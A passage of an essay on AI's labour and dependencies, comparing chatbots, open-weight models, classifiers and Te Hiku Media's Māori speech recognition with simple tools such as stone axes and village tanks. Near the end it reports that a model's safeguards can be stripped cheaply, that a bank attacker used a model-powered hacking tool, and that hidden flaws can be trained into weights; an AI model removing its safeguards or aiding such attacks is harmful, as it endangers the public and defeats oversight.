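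More recent research has found poor conditions in several countries. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labour rights group Equidem interviewed moderators and data labellers in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. The workers described anxiety, depression, insecure contracts and confidentiality agreements that made them afraid to talk about their work. Such agreements are a deliberate way of hiding labour. A Kenyan psychiatrist also diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta. Because they were part of a lawsuit and had moderated social media rather than trained chatbots, the figure does not show how common the illness is among AI workers, though both jobs involve reading or watching abuse all day.

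Some data workers in rich countries are also poorly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About a quarter relied on public assistance, and two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. A union that wants to recruit these workers may hear mostly from dissatisfied ones, so the survey is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

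That September, the Guardian found somewhat higher pay among Americans who rated answers from Google's AI for GlobalLogic, a contractor. General raters started at $16 an hour and specialists at $21. Some said their time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. A shorter limit is also a problem for the chatbot's users, because hurried raters are more likely to approve wrong answers.

### Expert annotators and data made by models

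As models improve, ordinary annotators find fewer of the models' mistakes, so developers need people who can judge a legal argument or a medical diagnosis. Mercor, a company that recruits such people, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. Those figures imply about 17,600 hours of work a day, more than Sama's contracts would have bought in total.

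| Work | Place | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling abusive text for OpenAI, 2021–22 | Kenya | $1.32 to $2 after tax |
| AI data work of various kinds, 2025 | United States | $15 (median) |
| Rating Google's AI answers, 2025 | United States | $16 to $21 (starting pay) |
| Work through Mercor, 2025 | Several countries | More than $85 (average) |

High pay has not made the work secure, and the average can hide much lower wages. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people had earned $21 an hour, and offered many of them similar work at $16. Two months earlier the AI company xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators while announcing plans to hire many more specialists. Demand for experts may therefore do little for the lowest-paid workers.

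Developers also replace annotators with models. NVIDIA reported in 2024 that models had generated more than 98 per cent of the data it used to teach its Nemotron-4 model to follow instructions. People had annotated only about 20,000 examples. In mathematics and programming, software often marks the answers. These methods reduce the human work needed for each example, but the models that generate and mark the data learned from earlier human work, which is harder to trace.

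Annotators sometimes use a model to do work that the customer thinks a person is doing. In a small study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers given a summarising task had used a model for it.

The pay figures also help to decide between Harvey and Hornborg. If OpenAI had paid Sama $50 an hour instead of $12.50, the full 16,000 hours would have cost an extra $600,000, a small sum compared with the $1 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. If each of NVIDIA's 20,000 examples had taken an hour at $85, they would have cost $1.7 million, also a small sum for a company of its size. Developers now spend far more than that on experts and still expand. Cheap labelling therefore looks like a saving that companies chose to make, and chatbots would exist without it. This favours Harvey, at least for labelling,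 and makes the low wages harder to excuse. The answer may be different for products with small budgets that need constant human checking.

### Hornborg's exception for information technology

In a 2012 podcast, Hornborg explained why he exempted information technology and medicine from his critique of technology, according to a note by EJOLT, an environmental justice project in which he was a partner. The note does not give his reasons. He may have thought that computing needed few resources for what it did, since copying a file uses almost none, or that both fields were worth the resources and labour they required. The second reason fits medicine better, because hospitals use a great deal of equipment and energy. It also fits *Submitting to Objects*, where he recognised the hidden labour behind computers, writing that a computer may save its owner time at the expense of workers in places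 such as mines.

If he exempted computing because it used few resources, much of that justification does not apply to large AI systems. Their growing electricity demand and short-lived servers require more copper, chips and mining. A small open-weight model on a laptop that someone already owns would still qualify for the exemption. If he exempted computing because its benefits justified the harm, he would have to judge AI by its uses. A model that helps a clinic find tumours has a better claim to exemption than one that fills websites with advertising, although both may run on the same chips. People who live beside a copper mine could still object that they suffer the harm while others benefit from the diagnoses.

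AI's hardware also only partly fits his picture of rich regions living off poor ones. The mines and some of the data labelling are in poorer countries, but the most expensive steps are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the engineers are well paid. To repeat his cotton calculation for AI, researchers would need the hours of labour and hectares of land used at every stage from mining to labelling. Companies have most of these figures but publish few of them.

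## Simple tools also depend on wider systems

Hornborg traced a cotton mill's supplies to overseas plantations, and an anthropologist could trace a stone axe in the same way. The axe's owner may depend on traders and on a quarry he has never seen, and his wife may need his permission to use it. If simple tools also involve distant labour and unequal power, they are less independent than the distinction between tools and technologies suggests.

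### The Standard View

The American anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger made this objection in *Social Anthropology of Technology* (1992), where he attacked a set of assumptions he called the Standard View. On this view, people invent things to meet needs, the task determines an object's basic form, and culture adds only decoration. The view also holds that history leads from simple tools, which people made and controlled themselves, to complex machines that control people. Enthusiasts and critics of technology can both accept this account, though the critics regret the outcome.

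Pfaffenberger replied that pre-industrial people also worked within systems of the kind Hughes described, which Pfaffenberger called sociotechnical systems. These systems often included ritual. In the Trobriand Islands, for instance, Bronisław Malinowski had found that a garden magician's rites opened each stage of the farming year, so the rites also served as a timetable.

The anthropologist Olivier Gosselain also rejects the Standard View, and cites Heather Lechtman's study of Andean metalwork as evidence. To give copper a golden surface, Andean smiths mixed gold into it and then removed copper from the surface until the gold showed. In most of the world, people covered the copper with gold leaf instead. Lechtman argued that Andean people expected an object's appearance to match its inner nature, so using gold leaf would have been a kind of cheating.

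This is good evidence that efficiency alone doesn't determine how people make things. But it doesn't show that the smith depended on anyone the way a chatbot's user depends on its supplier, because a supplier can cut off a user who doesn't pay, and nobody can take away a belief for that reason. Water is a better test of this kind of dependence.

### Sharing water in Sri Lanka

In the dry zone of Sri Lanka, villagers have long grown rice below small reservoirs known as tanks. An earth dam holds back the monsoon rain, and a channel carries the water down to the fields. The equipment is simple, but farmers near the dam can take as much water as they want before it reaches anyone else.

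Villagers had customs to deal with this. In Pul Eliya, which the British anthropologist Edmund Leach studied in the 1950s, families held plots in different parts of the field, so those who farmed near the dam often farmed further down too. In a dry year, villagers in the region could also agree to plant only the land closest to the tank and divide it among themselves for the season. Suppose 50 families own two acres each, and the tank holds enough water for 60 acres. If the families nearest the dam water their own land first, 30 families get a full crop and 20 get nothing, whereas sharing the 60 acres lets every family plant 1.2 acres.

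In the twentieth century the government built much larger irrigation schemes and settled landless families on them. Pfaffenberger (1990), in *The Harsh Facts of Hydraulics*, judged almost all the schemes fruitless. Settlers at the top of a channel took too much water, and many at the bottom fell into debt and lost control of their land. Other observers blamed the physics of canals, which gives the people upstream an advantage, but Pfaffenberger blamed planners who had copied the dams and channels without the customs that had limited that advantage.

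He was right that the physics was the same in both places, but the old customs might not have worked on the new schemes. Villagers who share a tank are often relatives, whereas the settlers were mostly strangers. Even in the villages, some families held larger shares than others.

Scholars have also used Sri Lanka's large ancient irrigation works as evidence that such systems bring centralised states with them, much as Mumford thought. In a study of the country around Sigiriya, a fifth-century capital, the archaeologist Eva Myrdal argues instead that irrigation had no independent role in centralisation. She mentions that Sri Lanka still had 25,000 minor irrigation schemes in the mid-1980s. That figure shows that a great deal of irrigation is possible on a small scale, though it can't show who ran the ancient works.

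A farmer whose fields lie below a village tank is therefore part of a system and cannot easily leave it. But he has a say in how it is run, unlike a settler who must wait for a government department to open a gate.

### Stone axes and steel axes

The best-known study of a simple tool and its system is Lauriston Sharp's *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952), which describes the axes of Aboriginal groups, including the Yir Yoront, on the Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. Sharp, an American anthropologist, worked with these groups for 29 months between 1933 and 1935.

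A Yir Yoront man could make an axe from a stone head, a wooden handle and some gum, but the coast where he lived had no suitable stone. The heads came from quarries about 400 miles to the south through a chain of trading partners. In return, the Yir Yoront sent spears tipped with stingray barbs. On the coast a dozen spears bought one axe head, while 150 miles inland a single spear was enough. Men did much of this trading at large gatherings in the dry season, when people also met for initiation ceremonies.

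Women used the axes most, largely to cut firewood, but only men could own them. A woman had to borrow one from her husband or another male relative, and younger men often had to borrow from older ones. The axe was clearly a tool, but getting one meant accepting the authority of older men, who relied on people hundreds of miles away.

Missionaries then began giving steel axes to women and young men as well. Some older men, who kept their distance from the missions, ended up borrowing axes from women and boys. Trading partners and the gatherings mattered less. In Yir Yoront belief, myths assigned every important object to a particular clan, but no myth accounted for the steel axe. Sharp predicted that the whole system of belief would collapse.

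Sharp's prediction did not come true. In *Goods and Gods*, John Taylor reports that when he went to the nearby settlement of Edward River in 1968, its residents, who included some Yir Yoront, knew their clans' totems and had adapted their myths to explain white people, guns and books. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them. Before writing *Goods and Gods*, Taylor had tested Sharp's prediction in a thesis that compared life before and after the settlement (Taylor 1984).

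Taylor thinks the anxiety Sharp saw in the 1930s was a short-term worry about securing a regular supply of European goods. People solved this by inviting the Anglican Church to set up a mission, which it did in 1938. The missionaries brought the goods, but they also banned the old funeral practices and suppressed the customary ways of settling grievances. By 1988 the settlement had serious problems with alcohol and violence. Taylor does not try to explain the origins of these problems, so the survival of the old beliefs does not prove that the change did little harm.

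The same steel axe undermined older men's authority when missionaries gave it to anyone they chose, but later fitted in with male ownership. Its effect depended on who distributed it and under what rules. The change in supply was more lasting. A trading partner to the south had a reason to keep the exchange going because it wanted spears, whereas a mission didn't need anything the Yir Yoront made.

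In South America some people went to much greater lengths to get metal tools. In *The Revolution of the Ax* (1959), the anthropologist Alfred Métraux writes that the Mojos of Bolivia, who had been peaceful farmers, hunted slaves for the Spanish to earn axes and knives. The Conibos of the Ucayali river wanted to monopolise the supply, and threatened to kill a missionary if he went on giving tools to others. Métraux thought that nobody who had used iron tools could go back to stone, even though an iron axe is as easy to put down as a stone one.

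### How many people a skill needs

Even someone who can find all the materials nearby has to learn the skill from somebody. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Joseph Henrich (2004) argued that a population can become too small to keep its more difficult skills, however intelligent its members are.

In his model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most learners fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The model uses two numbers to describe how hard a skill is to pass on. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied, and the second, β, is how widely the results vary.

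Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Among *N* people, the best is then expected to be β ln *N* above the average. Those who copy the best person end up, on average, α − 0.577β below them. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the difference between these two amounts:

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The average therefore rises only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 learners. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The results below are for β = 1.

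| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 620 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | About 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | About 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the easiest of these skills would improve more slowly and the one of middle difficulty would start to decline. Variation between learners helps because it gives the next generation a better person to copy.

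Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. He estimated that 800 to 1,000 of them counted as learners of a given craft, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. The Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items, while mainlanders had hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

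Archaeologists have found Tasmanian bone tools that are at least 18,000 years old. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones vanished from the archaeological record at around the same time, and Europeans later reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. Stone tools, however, gradually improved. This is consistent with Henrich's model, in which simpler skills can improve while harder ones decline.

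Some archaeologists had suggested that Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them. In reply, Henrich pointed to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder but has similar food. People there fished, sewed clothing and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They had also kept in touch with larger populations to the north. The comparison is a strong reply to the idea that the climate made such tools useless, though the two places differ in many other ways.

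### Doubts about the model and Tasmania

Both the Tasmanian evidence and the mathematics are in dispute. Henrich reported Everett Bassett's suggestion that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of butchered seals. If so, Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answered that he would then have to explain why they never started.

A more damaging criticism is that Tasmanians lost the wrong tools. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), a review of the archaeology found that they lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, it seems to contradict the model, in which complex skills should be lost first. But nobody has measured α and β for these crafts, so it is hard to say which ones the model predicts should have gone.

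The timing doesn't fit well either. Bone tools took about 4,500 years to disappear, or 180 generations of 25 years. In the table, the average for the middle skill falls by more than half of β in each generation, which would ruin the craft within a few centuries. The decline could have taken 4,500 years only if the population stayed just below the threshold or something else slowed the loss.

The mathematical objection comes from Bentley and O'Brien. According to Krist Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), they think Henrich's result may depend on his use of the Gumbel curve and his assumption that everyone copies the best person. The choice of curve does matter. If the number of learners rises from 1,000 to 4,000, the best person's expected lead over the average grows by about 1.1 standard deviations in a Gumbel population, but by only about 0.4 with an ordinary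 bell curve. Henrich tried a second curve and got similar results, but it also had a long upper tail.

Direct tests have given conflicting results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But the causation may run the other way, since better tools can feed more people. Three years later, Collard co-wrote a review with Vaesen and others, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes Dwight Read's objection that some small populations have kept very complex technologies. Henrich (2006) replied to Read that by "skill" he had also meant knowledge.

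In the 2019 study, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over time only when people had one example to learn from, perhaps because several were too much to remember at once. But anyone can improve a paper plane by trial and error, whereas Henrich's model is about skills that people can't easily work out for themselves.

Researchers still often attribute lost technologies to shrinking or fragmented populations, according to *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025). The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to establish Henrich's threshold, but the more modest point that a craftsperson needs other people to learn from hardly depends on that case. Few people could invent netting, even if they can make a good fishing net.

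### Henrich's model with AI users

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to creative work with AI. It assumes that AI brings people's results closer to the best work but also makes them more alike, so both α and β fall. In one comparison, α was 20 per cent lower and β 5 per cent lower for people who took suggestions from AI but did the work themselves. Both were halved for people who let AI do most of the work.

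Putting these reductions into Henrich's formula, with 1,000 learners, α = 7 and β = 1, shows why the two kinds of use might compete.

| Use of AI | Average distance below the best person copied | Change in average skill per generation if everyone does the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | +0.48 |
| For suggestions | 5.1 | +1.51 |
| To do most of the work | 3.2 | +0.24 |

In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, people who handed their work to AI immediately did better than their neighbours, so others copied them. Once everyone had done so, progress was half as fast as it had been without AI. After 18 generations, a population that used AI for suggestions overtook one that handed over the work. But using AI for suggestions could prevail only if people belonged to separate groups that mixed little.

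The sizes of these reductions are assumptions, and other values would change the result. The model also leaves out new ideas that AI contributes, an omission that matters more as AI gets better at finding them. Even with these figures, handing the work to AI slows progress but doesn't reverse it, because halving both numbers doesn't change their ratio or, therefore, the threshold.

### Whips and washing machines

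Ingold drew attention to the people and animals that tools are used on. He observed that farmers and herders use tools to control other living things, whereas hunters do not. A herder's whip, harness and hobble force an animal to move or keep it from moving. Many hunters say that an animal offers itself to them, and Ingold thought that they use their weapons within a relationship of trust with the animal.

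The contrast is too neat, since hunters also use nets and traps, and a speared animal has not obviously consented. But the whip is a useful example because its owner can make it from a strip of hide, understand it completely and hang it up at night, yet its purpose is to make another creature obey. Asking whether the user is free does not reveal that purpose, or what a warehouse scanner does for a manager.

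In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found something similar when she asked why household appliances had not given American housewives more free time. A cast-iron stove burned much less wood than an open hearth, which mainly saved work for the men and boys who cut the wood. The woman still cooked, and because the stove could heat several pots at once, her family came to expect more elaborate meals. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, which brought washing back into the home, and people changed their clothes more often. When families bought cars, shops stopped delivering and mothers did the driving.

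The sociologist Joann Vanek estimated that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. The appliances did help, since families were cleaner and better fed. The division of housework also changed as more women took paid jobs. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of working age spent about 18 hours a week less on housework in 2005 than in 1900, and men about 13 hours more. Much of the work had moved from one person to another instead of disappearing.

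A washing machine, like Kaczynski's refrigerator, is useless without outside supplies. Cowan counted eight systems that modern households depend on, including water, electricity, gas, transport and health care.

### Who can bargain

People who prefer simple tools can concede most of this. The stone axe is a counterexample to Kaczynski's line between small-scale and organisation-dependent technology, because it was small in scale but needed a trade route 400 miles long. A better version of the distinction recognises that dependence varies in degree and kind. Under this version, the number of people a tool depends on matters less than whether its users know who those people are, can reach them and can bargain with them.

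| What someone depends on | Do they know who runs it? | Can they reach them? | Can they bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone axe heads, for an older Yir Yoront man | He knows his trading partner but not the quarry workers | Yes | Yes, with spears |
| A stone axe, for his wife | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Steel axes from a mission | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Water from a village tank, for a landholder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
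| Electricity for a washing machine | Only the company's name | By telephone | Hardly at all alone, but voters can regulate prices |

The first two questions are weaker tests than they seem. The wife knew who controlled the axe and could speak to him every day, but this did her little good. When a missionary gave her her own axe, she became dependent on a stranger but no longer needed her husband's permission. Some people were glad to escape the personal ties of small communities, which critics who miss those ties tend to forget.

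Bargaining power comes mostly from having something the other side wants or being able to go elsewhere. Someone who buys an axe in a shop doesn't know who forged it, but can go to another shop. People who couldn't bargain alone can sometimes bargain together through a union, a cooperative or a public regulator. Users of a large system can therefore have more bargaining power than users of a small one, although someone usually has to set up the institution that makes this possible.

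Having an alternative also depends on what people can still do for themselves. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a population in which using AI gradually reduces a person's unaided skill, which makes working without AI less attractive. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) uses a related model to examine when a population that relies on AI could return to working without it. If people imitate whoever is doing better, the first person to give up AI has to recover enough skill to do well before they are tempted to return to it. Whether they manage this depends on how fast people relearn the skill, not on how fast they lost it.

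Neither model uses data from real workers, but the second suggests a measurement an employer could make. A hospital negotiating with its AI supplier could have a few doctors work without the software and record how many weeks they take to get back to their old standard. If they take three weeks, the hospital can credibly threaten to leave, but if they take three years, the supplier can probably raise its price.

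## Five AI systems compared with tools

A hospital with its own copy of an AI model can bargain harder than one that rents access, because the supplier cannot take the copy away. The hospital would still need somebody to train the next version, so the copy makes it independent in one respect but not in another. How far this kind of independence goes varies a great deal among five kinds of AI system:

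- a hosted frontier chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs one of the most capable models on computers that the supplier controls;
- an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters on somebody's laptop;
- a small classifier, which sorts one kind of input into a few categories;
- speech recognition for the Māori language, which the New Zealand broadcaster Te Hiku Media built with recordings from its own community;
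- software that assigns tasks to workers and rates their performance.

### Vetter's matrix

In 2018 the German researcher Andrea Vetter published a scheme for judging how convivial a technology is. According to the abstract in P2P Foundation's *Matrix of Convivial Technology*, she developed it from research with German groups that were building things such as open-source cargo bikes and composting toilets. These groups favoured degrowth, the view that rich societies should deliberately produce and consume less. Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, explains the five dimensions of the scheme:

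- Relatedness is what the technology brings about between people.
- Access is who can make or use it, where and how.
- Adaptability is how far people can use it independently, change it or link it to other things.
- Bio-interaction is how it affects living things. Vetter wanted technologies to help natural processes as well as do less harm.
- Appropriateness is whether the result justifies what goes in, given the materials and skills available locally.

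Vetter considered each dimension at four levels of a technology's life: raw materials, production, use, and the infrastructure that use requires. This gives 20 fields, which contain pairs of opposite terms. In the field for access at the level of use, for example, one pair is "usable by an elite" and "usable by anyone". A group discusses where its technology falls between the two. A cargo bike might do well on production because a local workshop can weld the frame, but worse on materials because the steel comes from a distant mill.

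Meyers applied the matrix to predictive maintenance, in which sensors monitor a factory machine and a model estimates when it will need repair. She found three main obstacles to conviviality. The chips and algorithms are too complex for most people to make or understand, the hardware and electricity harm the environment, and the constant stream of data pushes firms towards cloud services run by a few multinational companies.

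The objection to chips is correct, but it applies equally to a pocket calculator, so it doesn't help much in comparing AI systems. Meyers recognises that parts of the matrix would rule out nearly all digital technology, and recommends using it to compare technologies instead of passing or failing them. Her version makes such comparisons harder for AI because it puts developing a model and running it at the same level, "use", although one company may train a model that thousands of others then run without that company's involvement.

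It is more informative to judge making, running and maintaining separately.

| System | Who can make it | Who can run it | Who can maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier chatbot | A few companies with many thousands of chips | The supplier | The supplier, who may change it without asking users |
| Open-weight model on a laptop | A company or a large research group | The user | The user can keep or adjust the copy, but a much better model has to come from a developer |
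| Small classifier | A hobbyist, using bought chips | Its owner | Its owner, who can retrain it |
| Te Hiku's speech recognition | A small organisation with a community behind it | The organisation | The organisation, while it can pay its engineers |
| Software that assigns work | A few programmers | An employer or platform | The employer or platform, and rarely the workers |

Of the five systems, the small classifier is most like a hammer. Molloy's *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models* describes a circuit board that costs about €35 and recognises spoken keywords without an internet connection. Such a device typically converts each second of sound into a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment, and a small model then scores every word on its list. A model with 20,000 parameters at one byte each takes up 20 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The Conversation reports that people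 have used similar devices to detect mosquito wingbeats, which helps prevent malaria, and in low-power collars for animal conservation.

A hobbyist can use an ordinary computer to train a model that recognizes spoken keywords. In 2018 Google published a dataset for this purpose, with more than 100,000 one-second recordings of single words spoken by some 2,600 people. The hobbyist depends on those people and on a chip factory, but nobody else can switch the device off afterwards, and many shops sell replacement boards. Some predictive maintenance could work the same way. A board attached to a pump can learn what normal vibration sounds like and light a lamp when the sound changes, without sending the readings anywhere.

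### Fitting a model into a laptop

A language model needs far more memory than a keyword detector, but software can compress each parameter from two bytes to half a byte.

| Parameters | At two bytes each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 gigabytes | 500 gigabytes |

Half a byte can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for two bytes. To limit the loss of precision, software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If a block's scale is 0.1, for instance, the software stores a parameter of 0.34 as 3 and later reads it back as 0.3. A block of 32 parameters needs 16 bytes for the parameters and perhaps 2 for the scale, so the 8 billion parameters take up about 4.5 gigabytes rather than 4. The model becomes slightly less accurate, but it fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory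 and leaves room for other programs.

Compression also makes the model faster, because the laptop has to read nearly all the parameters from memory to produce each fragment of text. If it can read 100 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most about 6 fragments a second from the 16-gigabyte version and 25 from the 4-gigabyte one, which is faster than most people read.

Training the same model at home is impractical. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion fragments of text. This took about 7 × 10²³ operations, at six operations per parameter for each fragment. A laptop performing 10 trillion operations a second would need about 2,300 years.

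The largest open-weight models are also out of reach for home users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the technology blog Interconnected, so a computer would need 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A university or company might buy such a machine, but most other users have to go through a hosting service.

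Three days after Moonshot introduced K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing a model's parameters lets its developer benefit from hardware that other companies have paid for. Giving the model away can therefore help the developer compete with richer rivals, and it can still sell subscriptions.

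### What downloading does and does not change

The developer of a downloaded model cannot raise the price of a user's copy, change its answers, read the user's requests or withdraw the copy. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a Chinese military project specified models from four developers for a network cut off from the internet, presumably because its planners valued independence from the developers.

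The user still can't examine how the developer made the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, reminded Krywko that "open weight" is not the same as "open source", which should also include enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the system. He worried that a model of unknown origin might send users' data to its developer. A file of parameters cannot do that unless other software connects it to a network, so an offline laptop is safe from this risk. But being offline does not protect the user from a bias or hidden flaw that the developer trained into the parameters.

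The law can also restrict what a user may do with a downloaded file. The programmer Willison (2026) compares the licences of two Kimi models. The K2 licence, from 2025, let anyone use the model, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display its name. The K3 licence goes further by requiring any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3 as a cloud service. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A person who runs K3 on their own machines is unaffected, but few people own machines that can run it.

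A model that is free to download still took money and labour to make. Somebody paid for the chips and the engineers, and people wrote and labelled the material that the model learned from, often for little or no pay. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with the support of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Citing federal investigations, the committees also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy some of their abilities. If so, American developers and their investors unwillingly paid for part of the training.

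A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Quinton and Stefani list obsolescence among the five threats to conviviality that Illich identified, and they apply it to people's knowledge as well as to equipment. A model from 2024 still writes as well as it did then, but it has no information about later events and may fall far behind what colleagues use. The owner can fine-tune it or connect it to a search engine, but they have to wait for a developer to release a much more capable model.

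This independence creates risks for other people. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, whereas the supplier of a hosted model can at least close an attacker's account. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip out a model's safeguards. It also cites public reports that the attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

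### American companies with Chinese models

Two House committees spent seven months studying why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, and published their report on 20 November 2026. Smalley (2026) summarises the answer in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*: the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The committees concluded that American developers offer nothing comparable at the price.

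They looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one.

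The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model, so Cursor's customers had been depending on Moonshot without knowing it. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can identify such dependencies.

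The chairmen, both Republicans, compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying this equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models could be worse, because people can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

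The companies' own evidence is less alarming. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Tracing a model may be harder than tracing a radio, as the chairmen say, but once a company has found it, replacing it is usually much easier because nobody has to climb a tower to do it.

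Technical dependence gives a supplier much more bargaining power when the customer rents a hosted model than when it runs a downloaded copy. Suppose the six-month replacement would occupy five engineers who cost $20,000 a month each, or $600,000 in total. If DoorDash rented the model, the supplier could demand several hundred thousand dollars more before switching became cheaper for DoorDash. But DoorDash runs its own copy, so the developer has no bill to increase.

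The developer's power comes from later versions. The committees point to the tighter licences and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness and control. President Xi Jinping called for both in a speech that July. If Beijing stopped future releases, American companies could keep using the copies they had while they looked for a replacement.

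The American government could force them to switch sooner. The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban may be justified on security grounds, because a model could contain flaws that ordinary tests miss. But the government would then be imposing the six months of work on any contractor in DoorDash's position.

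### A system built by its community

Te Hiku Media belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It began as a radio station and has decades of recordings, many of elders who grew up speaking Māori. Transcribing these by hand would have taken its staff years, so it decided to build software to do it.

In 2018 Te Hiku asked people across the country to read phrases aloud, with prizes for the groups that contributed most. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Engineers then trained a model to match the sounds to the written phrases, first with free software from Mozilla and later with software and chips from NVIDIA. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that the system transcribed Māori with 92 per cent accuracy. If that refers to words, about one word in twelve was wrong, so someone still had to check the text, though this is much quicker than typing it all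 out.

Te Hiku restricted use of the recordings by writing a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian and expects uses of the data to benefit Māori. Its leaders feared that companies would otherwise sell the language back to the people who had supplied it.

OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model it published in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and classed nearly 1,400 of those hours as Māori. Anyone can download and run Whisper, so in that respect it is more open than Te Hiku's system. But Māori speakers had no say in whether OpenAI used their recordings, and Te Hiku's staff criticised the company for this. Users can therefore have more freedom with an open-weight model even when the people whose speech was used to train it have less control.

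Te Hiku itself depends on NVIDIA's chips and on outside funding. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded it about NZ$13 million over seven years to develop its language technology. If such funding ended, the model would still run, but Te Hiku might lose the engineers who maintain it. Te Hiku also decides what happens to the recordings on behalf of the 2,500 volunteers, rather than leaving the decision to each of them.

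Batra and colleagues distinguish three scales at which craftspeople form relationships: with their tools and materials, with a community that shares knowledge, and with the wider infrastructure. Te Hiku's achievement is mostly at the community scale. Its engineers and volunteers know who made the recordings and why, but the engineers did not make the chips more accessible.

### The five systems on the six questions

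For each system, the table answers the six questions about skill, authority, stopping, choice, distance and labour. The answers describe typical cases, and an employer or a law could change several of them.

| | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model on a laptop | Small classifier | Te Hiku's speech recognition | Software that assigns work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
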